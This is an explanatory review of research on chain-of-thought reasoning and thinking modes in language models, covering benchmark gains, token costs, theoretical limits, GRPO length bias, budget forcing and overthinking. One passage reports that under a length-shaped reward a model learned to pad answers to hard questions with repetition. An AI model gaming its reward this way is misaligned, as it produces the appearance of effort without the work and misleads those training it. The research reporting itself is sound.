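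A model with a thinking block doesn't always write out the steps of a task. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models a document of a few hundred words and asked for the text between two character positions. With four worked examples in the prompt, the best model got 6.75% right and the others at most 0.5%. DeepSeek-R1-32B, one of the smaller models trained to imitate R1, averaged 381 thinking tokens on this task. The English documents had about 2,100 characters each and the random ones about 3,600, so it can't have been counting through them one character at a time.

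### Short chains from a prompt

Prompted chains of thought, which came before thinking modes, showed the same division between tasks. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin et al., 2024) combined results from more than 100 papers with its own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. In the published results, asking for steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without.

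Sprague and colleagues found that as much as 95% of the gain from chain-of-thought on MMLU came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. They also separated planning a solution from carrying it out, by having models translate a problem into a formal plan and then solve the plan in different ways. Written steps helped mainly with carrying out the plan, and a conventional solver program did this even better.

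Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested whether asking a model to think step by step still helps when the model already reasons without being asked. For *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, they ran each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 25 times per prompt. Compared with asking for a direct answer, the step-by-step prompt raised the average scores of two non-reasoning models, Gemini 2.0 Flash by 13.5 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11.7. Among the reasoning models, o3-mini gained 2.9 points and o4-mini 3.1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3. The prompt also made the reasoning models take 20% to 80% longer.

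So a prompt for steps adds little once a model already writes a long chain. This doesn't show how a prompted short chain compares with a long one, because the two groups contain different models. A hybrid model allows that comparison on the same weights. The sample prompt in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* includes an instruction to reason step by step in both modes, so Qwen3-8B's non-thinking replies are prompted short chains. Turning thinking on raised the model's score from 24.0% to 63.3% on AIME'24, from 47.9% to 59.1% on GPQA, and from 82.9% to 92.8% on MATH-500. The prompt therefore doesn't replace the long mode, at least for a model of this size.

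Models can solve nearly all easier problems with a short chain. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B solved 95.5% of the GSM8K school problems with thinking off and a limit of 512 tokens, so a long chain with all the space it needs could add at most 4.5 points. With thinking on, the same limit cut off almost every chain, and the score was 18.4%. In 2022, a few lines of working raised PaLM's score on these problems by 39 points. The first hundred tokens or so seem to provide most of the benefit of reasoning on school arithmetic, while thousands more help on AIME problems.

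### The price of an extra correct answer

The Qwen3-8B results also include average output lengths. On AIME'24, replies averaged 4,062 tokens with thinking off and 11,395 with it on. Over the exam's 30 problems, that is about 122,000 tokens for 7 correct answers without thinking and 342,000 tokens for 19 with it. Dividing the average length by the accuracy gives the number of tokens per correct answer, which is about 16,900 without thinking and 18,000 with it.

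A buyer deciding whether to switch on thinking needs a different figure, the cost of each *additional* correct answer:

(extra tokens per question) / (gain in accuracy) = (11,395 − 4,062) / (0.633 − 0.240) ≈ 18,600

The same calculation for the other two tests gives a very different picture:

| Test | Tokens per correct answer, thinking off | Tokens per correct answer, thinking on | Tokens per additional correct answer |
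|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 16,900 | 18,000 | 18,600 |
| MATH-500 | 1,160 | 4,720 | 34,500 |
| GPQA | 2,850 | 12,600 | 54,300 |

The long mode uses the fewest extra tokens per additional correct answer on the hardest maths problems. There it uses hardly more tokens per correct answer than the short mode, because the short mode spends thousands of tokens on problems it then gets wrong. On MATH-500, most of the extra tokens go to problems that the short mode already solves. On GPQA, the long mode gains about as many points as on MATH-500, but its reasoning is longer, so each additional correct answer takes 50% more tokens than on MATH-500.

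The two modes aren't interchangeable on AIME, despite their similar prices. The 24% of problems that the short mode solves will tend to be the easier ones, and running it again on a hard one may only produce another wrong answer. The long mode is also slower. At 50 tokens a second, for example, the average AIME reply would take about 80 seconds without thinking and nearly four minutes with it.

Thinking can raise costs proportionally less when a model works as an agent. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) studies the software that lets a model read files, run commands and fix code. In one such program, Claude Code, the model HY4-Preview solved 23 of 45 hard programming tasks with thinking on and 18 with it off. An attempt cost 2.86 yuan with thinking and 2.14 without, an increase of a third. As on AIME, the cost per solved task hardly changed, at about 5.60 yuan with thinking and 5.35 without.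 Each additional solved task cost about 6.50 yuan. But each setting was run only once, and switching thinking off lost nine tasks and gained four others, a split that chance could easily produce.

### Newer models on other kinds of task

By 2026, researchers had run the same comparison on conversations, spelling, surveys and professional exams. The long mode's gains on these tasks were mostly small, and some of its losses may come from how the tests were set up.

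*UniDial-EvalKit* (2026) tests models on conversations with several turns. It ran two recent open-weight models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B, with thinking off and on:

| Test | Gemma off | Gemma on | Qwen off | Qwen on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo (memory of long conversations) | 66.4 | 67.9 | 66.8 | 69.1 |
| MathChat (maths) | 73.1 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 78.0 |
| MemoryCode (coding instructions given earlier) | 44.9 | 45.8 | 26.4 | 22.1 |
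| MT-Bench-101 (general chat) | 92.6 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 95.0 |
| PersonaMem (a user's preferences) | 79.3 | 79.5 | 65.4 | 72.5 |
| Multi-IF (following instructions) | 75.0 | 73.5 | 67.2 | 51.5 |
| SafeDialBench (resisting harmful requests) | 51.6 | 55.2 | 61.3 | 76.1 |
| Average | 69.0 | 70.2 | 65.3 | 66.3 |

Both averages rose by about one point, while Gemma's output grew to 3.7 times its former length and Qwen's to 5.5 times. Within Qwen's average, safety rose by almost 15 points and instruction following fell by almost 16. Those two changes matter far more than the average to a company choosing a setting.

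Cut-off replies may explain much of Qwen3's 16-point loss on Multi-IF in thinking mode. The thinking runs had a limit of 4,096 tokens per turn, including the reasoning. Each conversation is scored by its worst turn, so one cut-off reply can lower the score of an otherwise good conversation. In the main comparison, where the limit was 1,024 tokens, four of the five thinking models scored below 35 on this test. Qwen3's IFEval score hardly changed between modes, which also makes it less likely that thinking made the model that much worse at following instructions.

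Larni and colleagues report a clearer case of harm. They asked Qwen3.6-27B whether 800 strings of letters were palindromes, which read the same in both directions. Half of them were. The model had to reply with only the answer, in a fixed format, so thinking off was close to having no written steps at all. These are the percentages it got right:

| Worked examples in the prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on |
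|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 95.5 |
| One | 89.9 | 81.9 |
| Four | 95.2 | 88.6 |

Given four examples, the model recognised 363 of the 400 real palindromes with thinking off, but only 309 with it on. In both modes, it almost never accepted a string that wasn't a palindrome. The reported statistics imply that the model got 55 strings right only with thinking off and 2 only with it on, so the difference isn't noise.

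Larni and colleagues suggest that the reasoning text interferes with answers the model would otherwise get right. This can't fully explain the result, because thinking helped when there were no examples. Each example was a question followed directly by its answer, which may have taught the model to cut its reasoning short or do it carelessly. DeepSeek had also found that worked examples made R1 perform worse. Thinking didn't hurt on every task with letters. With four examples, it raised Qwen's accuracy at counting the characters in a string from 98% to 100%.

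Gemma-4-31B scored almost exactly the same in both modes on most of these tasks. Larni and colleagues conclude that its reasoning added nothing useful, but their log shows zero thinking tokens for Gemma on every task. Either the counter failed or Gemma never reasoned. If it never reasoned, the scores are not evidence about whether reasoning helps.

Predicting people's opinions is a task with little to derive or check. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, gave three open-weight models the survey answers of 500 people in Germany and had the models predict each person's replies to 183 further questions. Near misses earned partial credit. Thinking changed average accuracy by no more than two points for any of the models, though it took Qwen3 21 times as long, Gemma 4 five times and Ministral 3 three times. (The thinking runs also had larger token limits, which contributed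 to the delay.)

Accuracy captures only part of the benefit here, because a model can score well by predicting a typical answer for everyone. Qwen3 got about 65% even with no information about the person. Kinzinger and Hartmann also measured whether the predictions put people in the right order, for example from least to most satisfied. On this measure, where 1 is a perfect correlation, thinking raised Qwen3's score by 0.073 and Gemma 4's by 0.036, and left Ministral 3's roughly unchanged. These gains could justify the longer reasoning if the aim is to tell customers apart.

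Only the Gemma pair used the same weights in both modes, and its reasoning came from a special prompt. The Qwen and Ministral pairs each consisted of two separately trained models, so switching to thinking also changed the weights.

The average gain was also small on actuarial questions, even though actuarial exams involve plenty of calculation. *ActuBench* (Schmidt, 2026) tested 50 models on 100 multiple-choice questions about insurance and pensions. Six closed models came in both a standard and a reasoning version. The reasoning versions scored about 3.5 points higher on average and cost about 2.5 times as much. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 85% to 98% at 4.7 times the cost, most of the others gained one to four points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost two. With 100 questions, differences of a few points may be due to chance, so only the Opus result stands out.

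The multiple-choice format probably limited the gain, because a model can often find the right option by ruling out the others. Several models also already scored near 100%. On a separate set of 100 calculation problems without answer options, the strongest reasoning models scored about 85% and strong non-reasoning models about 70%. These models were not matched pairs, but the wider gap fits Qwen's table, where thinking helps when a model has to derive the answer.

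### Questions about pictures

A long chain can correct a mistake in the text, but it helps less if the model misread the picture. *MMR-Life* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,646 multiple-choice questions about everyday scenes, with about seven images per question. In a typical question, the model sees pictures from several surveillance cameras and has to work out the order in which a person passed them. All models got the same chain-of-thought prompt, so the non-thinking models could write short chains.

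The closed thinking models generally did better than the closed non-thinking ones, but the open thinking models had no such advantage. The best of them, VL-Rethinker-72B, scored 39.7%, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a non-thinking model of the same size, scored 40.2%. The thinking model was four points ahead on deduction and almost five behind on analogies. GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 58.7%, but scored only 17% on spatial questions. Guessing among the five options would give 20%, and people scored 80%.

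These were mostly models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But a thinking model still needs something to check its reasoning against. If it counts four chairs in an image of five and reasons only from that count, every later step will be consistent with the mistake. To correct it, the model would have to go back to the image and get a different count.

### Similar scores, different token bills

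Models vary widely in how much they write when they think, and the longest chains don't always come with the highest scores. In the conversation tests in *UniDial-EvalKit*, Qwen3.6-27B averaged about 2,050 output tokens with thinking on, and Gemma-4-31B about 1,270, yet Gemma scored almost four points higher. Gemma led by about as much with thinking off, so its shorter reasoning didn't erase its lead.

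Token counts alone don't show which model needs less computing, because each token from a larger model takes more. As a rough rule, the computing per token grows with the number of parameters the model uses for it. Gemma uses 31 billion and Qwen 27 billion, but Gemma's average reply still needs almost 30% less computing. The adjustment matters more when the models differ greatly in size. On AIME'24, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B both generate about 11,400 thinking tokens on average, but the larger model needs roughly three and a half times as much computing.

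*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five leading model families, each at the lightest reasoning setting it offered. The average number of reasoning tokens per call still varied around a hundredfold between providers. Comparing several models "with thinking on" may therefore mean comparing a few lines of reasoning with several pages. The study can't show whether the longer chains were any better, because moral judgments have no answer key.

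Models with equal scores can differ in cost by more than a factor of ten. Four models tied for first place on Schmidt's 100 multiple-choice questions with 98%. Running all the questions cost about 9 cents with the cheapest of the four and more than $1.50 with the most expensive. Much of the difference comes from their prices, which ranged from $1 to $25 per million output tokens. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 97%, and one provider offered it at 60 cents per million.

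## The view that longer reasoning is better reasoning

People who hold this view think a long chain of thought lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve with a short one. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) describes long chains as a different kind of reasoning, in which a model can continue a derivation for hundreds of steps. Developers used to need extra software that called a model many times to compare partial solutions or criticise a draft. A reasoning model can do both within one reply.

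### What a model can't compute in one pass

Part of the case for longer reasoning is mathematical. Most current language models are transformers, which run through a stack of layers once to produce each token. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so each token gets 36 rounds of computation, however hard the question is. A layer can do many calculations in parallel, but a calculation that needs the result of another has to wait for a later layer. Writing a token gets around this limit because the model reads the token back in at the first layer, so the next pass can start from the previous pass's result.

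As an invented example, suppose each of eight boxes contains the number of another box:

| Box | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains | 5 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If each numbered box holds the number of another box, a model can be asked which box it reaches after six hops from box 1. A model that can write out its steps does one lookup for each number it writes (5, 8, 4, 6, 2, 7), while a model that has to answer immediately must fit all six hops into one pass through its layers.

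The model doesn't necessarily need six rounds for this. It could first work out where two hops lead from every box, then combine those results to get four hops, and so on. Doubling like this could cover 1,000 hops in about ten rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of hops, and the number of layers is fixed, so this method will also fail on a long enough chain of boxes.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how a transformer's abilities depend on the number of tokens it can write before answering. They let this number grow with the length of the input, n:

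| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems in L |
| About n | At least everything a finite-state machine can recognise |
| Any fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems in P |

TC⁰ contains the problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of parallel rounds, however long the input. L contains those that a computer can solve with very little memory, and P contains those that it can solve in time bounded by some power of the input length. A finite-state machine reads its input once and tracks only which of a fixed set of states it is in. A transformer can imitate t steps of a simple computer by writing roughly t tokens.

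Merrill and Sabharwal study idealised transformers whose internal numbers gain a few bits of precision as the text gets longer. To prove what written steps make possible, they also assume that the model has a slightly more flexible normalisation step than usual, and that attention, the mechanism for looking up earlier tokens, spreads evenly over the tokens it selects and ignores the current one. The comparison between the rows also depends on standard conjectures, such as the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than P.

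Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, assume that a transformer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, which is closer to the 16- or 32-bit numbers in real models. Without written steps, such a transformer can only solve problems in AC⁰, a smaller class than TC⁰. If the input is long enough, it can't even tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. With T written steps, it can work through any circuit of T logic gates by writing the output of one gate at a time. The proof allows different weights for each input length, and the model's internal vectors have to grow slowly with the input. The construction also fits Wei and colleagues' result with a row of dots, since dots carry no results forward.

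Li and colleagues then trained small transformers from scratch on several tasks. One task was to work out the combined effect of a series of shuffles of five items. Models that wrote down the arrangement after each shuffle could solve it. To test whether the written steps helped only by giving the models more to learn from, the researchers trained other models to predict the same intermediate arrangements without being able to read their predictions back in. Models without written steps were mostly about 20% accurate, the same as guessing.

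The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. They also don't cover checking or backtracking, because every step in the proofs is right the first time. Following six pointers takes six written numbers, which is a short chain of thought. So the theory supports long chains for problems with many serial steps, but not spending thousands of tokens on a problem that takes ten. When a problem does need many steps, there may be no way to shorten the chain. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) cites lower bounds on how much a transformer has to write to solve various standard problems.

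### Answers that grew without a reward for length

Supporters of long reasoning see the increasing length of R1-Zero's answers during training as the best evidence for their view. DeepSeek didn't reward the model for writing more or for checking its work, so presumably it came to do both because longer answers were more often correct.

Some details in *DeepSeek-R1* fit this explanation. R1-Zero reached 90% to 95% accuracy on the easier problems in the MATH collection early in training and stayed there, while its accuracy on the hardest level climbed from about 55% to about 90%. The finished R1 tends to use fewer than 100 tokens for 1 + 1 and far more for problems it often gets wrong.

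DeepSeek also counted uses of ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found five to seven times as many by the end of training. But longer answers contain more of most words, so length alone would account for some of this increase. The word "wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the token limit at step 8,200, which may have contributed to the spike.

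Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, studied when training produces long chains and when these help. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on either long or short solutions to maths problems. With long solutions, its MATH-500 score passed 70% and was still rising after 3.5 billion tokens of training data. With short ones, its score levelled off below 55%, and increasing the training data from about 0.25 to 1.5 billion tokens added only about three points. Reinforcement learning then raised the long-chain model's score by more than three points and left the short-chain model's almost unchanged. The long and short solutions came from different teacher models, so part of the gap may be due to the teachers.

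Length alone doesn't explain the gain. Yeo and colleagues also built artificial long chains. They prompted a short-chain model for one action at a time, such as breaking down the problem or solving a step, had a stronger model write the reflections, and joined the pieces. A model trained on these chains scored 48.2% on MATH-500, compared with 54.1% for one trained on about the same number of chains from a real reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, the scores were 52.4% and 59.4%.

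When two models that had already learned long chains were rewarded only for correct answers, they kept writing more until they hit the 16,000-token limit, and their accuracy collapsed. Yeo and colleagues stabilised the length with a reward that favoured shorter correct answers and penalised wrong answers less if they were longer, so that the model would keep trying when it was unlikely to be right. But with enough training, the model learned to pad its answers to hard questions with repetition. It also used the word "alternatively" less, a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. A penalty for repeated phrases largely fixed this.

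Large gains are possible without any growth in length. Yeo and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics. Its answers first got shorter and then longer, but never longer than they had been at the start, and words such as "wait" and "alternatively" became no more common. They compared this with fine-tuning the same base model on long chains:

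| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 13.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 77.4 | 23.3 |
| Fine-tuning on long chains | 84.0 | 24.4 |
| Both | 85.9 | 26.9 |

Most of the improvement over the base model therefore came without longer reasoning, though the long chains helped somewhat. The result isn't quite a failed replication of R1-Zero, because the model had about one hundredth as many parameters and a training limit of 4,096 tokens. Yeo and colleagues suspect that the model was too small or had already seen too many short solutions.

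### Does the training algorithm favour long answers?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a more basic objection in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They argue that GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, makes wrong answers longer even when the added text is useless.

In the version of GRPO they analyse, the algorithm averages over the tokens in each answer. Every token in answer i therefore gets the answer's advantage divided by the answer's length:

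weight per token = Aᵢ / |oᵢ|

where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens. Take the earlier example in which one answer out of four was right and each wrong answer had an advantage of −0.58. Suppose that one wrong answer has 200 tokens and another has 2,000:

| Wrong answer | Advantage | Weight per token, with division | Weight per token, without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | −0.58 | −0.0029 | −0.58 |
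| 2,000 tokens | −0.58 | −0.00029 | −0.58 |

Both answers are equally wrong, but training discourages each token of the longer one only a tenth as strongly. Over many updates, the model's wrong answers get longer. Among right answers, training favors short ones because it reinforces each of their tokens more strongly. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a related training method produced shorter outputs when it used only right answers than when it used both right and wrong ones.

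The effect of this length bias depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the two roughly balance in a typical GRPO step, so the bias has little effect, but that it matters more in GSPO, a later variant. When a model gets most of its training questions wrong, the bias favours longer answers overall, so hard training sets are the most likely to produce growth in length that looks like deeper reasoning.

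Liu and colleagues removed the division by length, along with the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. They called the result Dr. GRPO and compared it with the original GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. With both algorithms, answers got longer as the reward rose. Once the reward began to level off, answers kept growing with GRPO but grew more slowly with Dr. GRPO. On the tests, wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about the same. Some of the growth was therefore an artefact, but the growth that accompanied better performance remained after the correction, though not in every model. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, much of the apparent growth disappeared.

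Liu and colleagues also measured the average length of answers to 500 MATH problems, in characters, before and after DeepSeek's training:

| Answers | DeepSeek-V3 Base | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 621 | 4,965 |
| Wrong | 1,039 | 8,206 |

Right answers grew eightfold in length, as much as wrong ones. On its own, the bias from dividing by length should have made right answers shorter, so it probably doesn't explain all of R1-Zero's growth in length. It could still have contributed indirectly, because a model can't predict which of its answers will be wrong, and wordiness learned from wrong answers could spread to right ones. The bias may not have affected R1-Zero at all, because the GRPO formula in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't divide by length and it isn't clear which version DeepSeek ran.

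Experiments with other algorithms may have the same problem. PPO, the older alternative, has no length bias in theory, but Liu and colleagues found one in all five open-source implementations they checked. One of these was OpenRLHF, which Yeo and colleagues used, so the runaway lengths in their experiments may have had the same cause. Later algorithms weight tokens differently. DAPO, for example, gives every token in a group of answers the same weight. *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes both DAPO and Dr. GRPO as partial fixes.

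Fixing the bias seems to change response length more than ability. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) found the same performance trends with Dr. GRPO as with the original GRPO in experiments on what models learn from right and wrong answers.

Even if the remaining growth is real, the checking that came with it may not have made the model better. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared those that contained reflection with those that didn't. In nearly half of the cases, the answers with reflection were no more accurate. This is weaker evidence against reflection than it seems, because a model may be more likely to reflect when an attempt is already going wrong. Equal accuracy could then mean that reflection corrected some of those attempts.

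### Raising the thinking budget

A more direct test is to vary how long a trained model can think. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* plots Qwen3-235B-A22B's scores on four benchmarks against its thinking budget. The scores rise smoothly as the budget grows, and the Qwen team concludes that a larger budget makes the model more capable.

However, a thinking budget can only shorten a chain. If the model would have stopped by itself after 8,000 tokens, budgets of 16,000 and 32,000 produce the same answer. The curves therefore show how much accuracy the model loses when the software interrupts its reasoning, but not what would happen if it reasoned for longer than it normally does.

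The low end of such a curve can be very steep even on easy questions. In *The Coupling Tax*, Qwen3-8B in thinking mode solved 3.0% of the GSM8K school problems with a limit of 128 tokens, 18.0% with 256 and 56.9% with 512. School arithmetic doesn't need 500 tokens of reasoning, but this model's chains were usually longer than that, and only 37% of its replies ended before the 512-token limit. The limit applied to the whole reply, so it was stricter than a thinking budget of the same size.

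A steady rise in accuracy with the reasoning budget also doesn't show that a model needs that much reasoning to reach each score. *Mid-Think* (2026) reports such a rise for Qwen3-14B on MATH-500, but other prompt formats reached similar accuracy with much shorter chains.

Asking a model to think for a certain length works less well than enforcing a limit. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 thinking tokens on GSM8K problems when the prompt asked for 256, and 735 when it asked for 1,024. Accuracy was the same at every setting. This is only weak evidence against the view that longer reasoning is better, because the actual lengths differed by less than a factor of two and the problems were easy.

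The bomb-defusing test in *Sanzaru* is more favourable to the view. Qwen-3.8-Flash made 216 attempts at each setting. Compared with thinking off, a cap of 4,096 thinking tokens cut the number of attempts that ran out of time from 75 to 41, but the number that ended in a wrong action rose from 97 to 109. So a moderate amount of thinking helped teams to act, without making their actions more accurate. With no cap, only 87 attempts failed. In 51 of these the team never acted, so at most 36 can have ended in a wrong action. The gain was largest on tasks where the bomb changes and several actions in a row have to be right, with success rising from 8.3% with thinking off to 50.0% with no cap. Long reasoning should help most on such tasks, because each action depends on what happened before it.

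### Making a model think for longer

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model has to continue past the point where it would normally stop. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had a Google reasoning model write a solution to each. They then picked 1,000 questions that were well formatted, hard and varied. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these questions and their solutions took 26 minutes on 16 processors and produced s1-32B, a reasoning model.

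They controlled its length with a method called budget forcing. To shorten a chain, the software closes the thinking block, much as Qwen3's thinking budget does. To lengthen one, it blocks the closing marker whenever the model would write it and adds the word "Wait", and the model continues reasoning. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to finish. After the added "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and got three.

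On AIME 2024, s1-32B scored 50.0% by itself and 56.7% with added "Waits". This is a gain of two problems, from 15 to 17. Muennighoff and colleagues also compared different words, each time preventing the model from stopping twice:

| Text added | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model stops by itself | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| None, but the model has to continue | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
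| "Alternatively" | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
| "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

Continuing without an added word didn't help, and it lowered the MATH-500 score by almost three points. "Wait" did best, but it beat "Hmm" by a single AIME problem, and the two-point gain on GPQA Diamond is four questions. These differences are too small to show that one word is better than another.

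The gains levelled off by the sixth time the software prevented the model from stopping. Doing this too often could make the model repeat itself in a loop, and the context window ultimately limited how long it could reason.

*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) argues that most of the rising curve in *s1* comes from cutting the model's reasoning short rather than extending it. Any model that needs 5,000 tokens will do worse with 1,000, so a curve like this is easy to produce. Extending the reasoning past the point where the model would normally stop is the more important test, and its results were erratic. The score of s1-32B rose with the fourth added "Wait" and fell with the fifth.

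Newer models don't necessarily benefit more from longer reasoning. *Budget Internalization* (2026) studies reinforcement learning under a fixed token limit. After this training, Qwen3.5-4B was more accurate within the limit but gained less from extra tokens beyond it. Adding "Wait" made the trained model write more but didn't restore those gains. R1-Zero, by contrast, improved when DeepSeek raised its limit during training and continued for another 2,200 steps. Models may need to train with a larger limit before it helps them much.

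## The view that most of the extra length is waste

Proponents of this view think a reasoning model usually finds its answer early and then uses most of its tokens to confirm it. Some also think the extra tokens make the model less accurate, so it would be right more often if it wrote less. There is good evidence of waste, at least on easy questions, but the evidence of harm is weaker than it first looks because a model also writes more when a question is hard for it.

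### Thirteen solutions to 2 + 3

In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) described what they called overthinking. When they asked several models for the sum of 2 and 3, the reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens as ordinary ones. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early Qwen reasoning model, reached the answer after 39 tokens but wrote 901 in total. It broke the sum into smaller steps, counted objects, checked by subtracting, and tried binary and Roman numerals. It reached the answer 13 times, using seven methods.

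To see how common this was, the researchers counted every part of a reply that stated an answer as a separate solution. On three sets of maths problems, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 averaged between three and five solutions per reply, and they wrote more solutions for easy problems than for hard ones. In more than 92% of the replies that contained a right answer, the first solution was already right. The table compares R1 with Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a maths model that writes short chains:

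| Test | Model | Accuracy | Solutions per reply | Tokens per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 95.8 | 1.0 | 317 |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 4.3 | 1,056 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 86.8 | 1.0 | 593 |
| MATH-500 | DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 4.3 | 2,704 |

On GSM8K, R1 wrote more than three times as much for a gain of 0.6 points, which looks like waste. On MATH-500 it gained almost 10 points, and the 92% figure doesn't show that its later solutions were useless, because up to 8% of its right answers may have come from a second or later attempt. Those answers could account for much of its lead. R1 also wrote about half of its reply before it first stated the right answer. That half was probably well over 1,000 tokens, longer than the other model's entire reply, so even R1's first solution was long.

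A check that confirms an answer can still be useful, because the model can't establish that the answer is correct without running it. A better test of waste is to remove the checks and see whether accuracy falls. Chen and colleagues did something close to this by training QwQ-32B-Preview on its own correct replies, with most of the redundant solutions cut out. On MATH-500, the trained model used 48.6% fewer tokens and was about as accurate as before.

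Newer models still overthink. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) asked the model for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. It wrote 22,276 reasoning tokens and took 21 minutes on his own hardware. With reasoning off, the same request took a little over two minutes, but the bicycle frame had the wrong shape and the pelican's feet missed the pedal. Willison called the slow drawing the best he had got from a model on a local machine, but said it was not worth the wait. When he asked for a drawing of a circle, the model spent several minutes planning a "geometric study" and returned an animation he hadn't asked for. Both runs with reasoning on used the model's default effort level, which is its highest, so a user can avoid much of the extra reasoning by choosing a lower one.

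The waste is easiest to see on questions the short mode already answers correctly. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) tests models on separate sets of simple and hard questions. Without thinking, Qwen3-235B-A22B got 96.9% of the simple questions right and 18.9% of the hard ones. Thinking could therefore add at most 3.1 percentage points on the simple set, however many tokens the model used. The low score on the hard set is a reason not to turn thinking off everywhere.

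### The shortest of twenty answers

A comparison between easy and hard questions can't show whether a given question deserves a long answer. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, therefore compared answers to the same question. They had four open-weight reasoning models answer each question 20 times, then scored the answer with the shortest thinking block, the one with the longest, and a random one. They left out answers whose thinking never finished. These are the average scores on three maths contests with 30 problems each:

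| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4 | 47.7 | 28.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.3 | 78.2 | 58.9 |

The often-cited 34.5% is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between Nemotron's shortest and longest answers. More than half of that gap arises because the longest answers are less accurate than a random one. A user who switched from taking the first answer, which is effectively random, to taking the shortest would gain 15.7 points with Nemotron and between 2 and 5 with the other models. On GPQA Diamond, the shortest answers did better by one to four points for three of the models and slightly worse for R1-0528.

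Hassid and colleagues turned this into a method called short-m@k. It starts k answers to the same question at once and stops them all as soon as m chains of thought are complete. It then picks the most common answer among those m, breaking ties in favor of the shortest chain. Ordinary majority voting waits for all k answers.

Here is an invented example with five attempts at a problem whose answer is 204:

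| Attempt | Thinking tokens if left to finish | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 204 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 180 |
| 3 | 7,000 | 204 |
| 4 | 12,000 | 180 |
| 5 | 16,000 | 180 |

Majority voting uses 45,000 tokens, makes the user wait for the 16,000-token chain to finish, and selects 180. With m = 3, the software stops all five attempts when the third one finishes. By then they have used 4,000, 6,000, 7,000, 7,000 and 7,000 tokens, 31,000 in total, and the vote selects 204. With m = 1, the software stops when the first attempt finishes at 4,000 tokens, uses 20,000 tokens in total, and takes that attempt's answer.

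In the experiments, short-3@k outperformed majority voting at every compute budget and was up to 33% faster. For R1-0528, its advantage was about four points at 100,000 tokens per question. Taking only the first finished answer worked best when tokens were scarce. With Nemotron, this method matched the accuracy of majority voting with up to 40% fewer tokens. With the other three models, majority voting overtook it once the total passed 45,000 to 100,000 tokens, depending on the model.

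Hassid and colleagues sorted the maths problems by how often each model solved them. R1-0528 used more thinking tokens on harder problems, averaging 13,000 on the easiest third and 28,400 on the hardest. Within each third, though, right answers took fewer tokens than wrong ones. On the hardest third, R1-0528's right answers averaged 23,000 tokens and its wrong ones 31,700.

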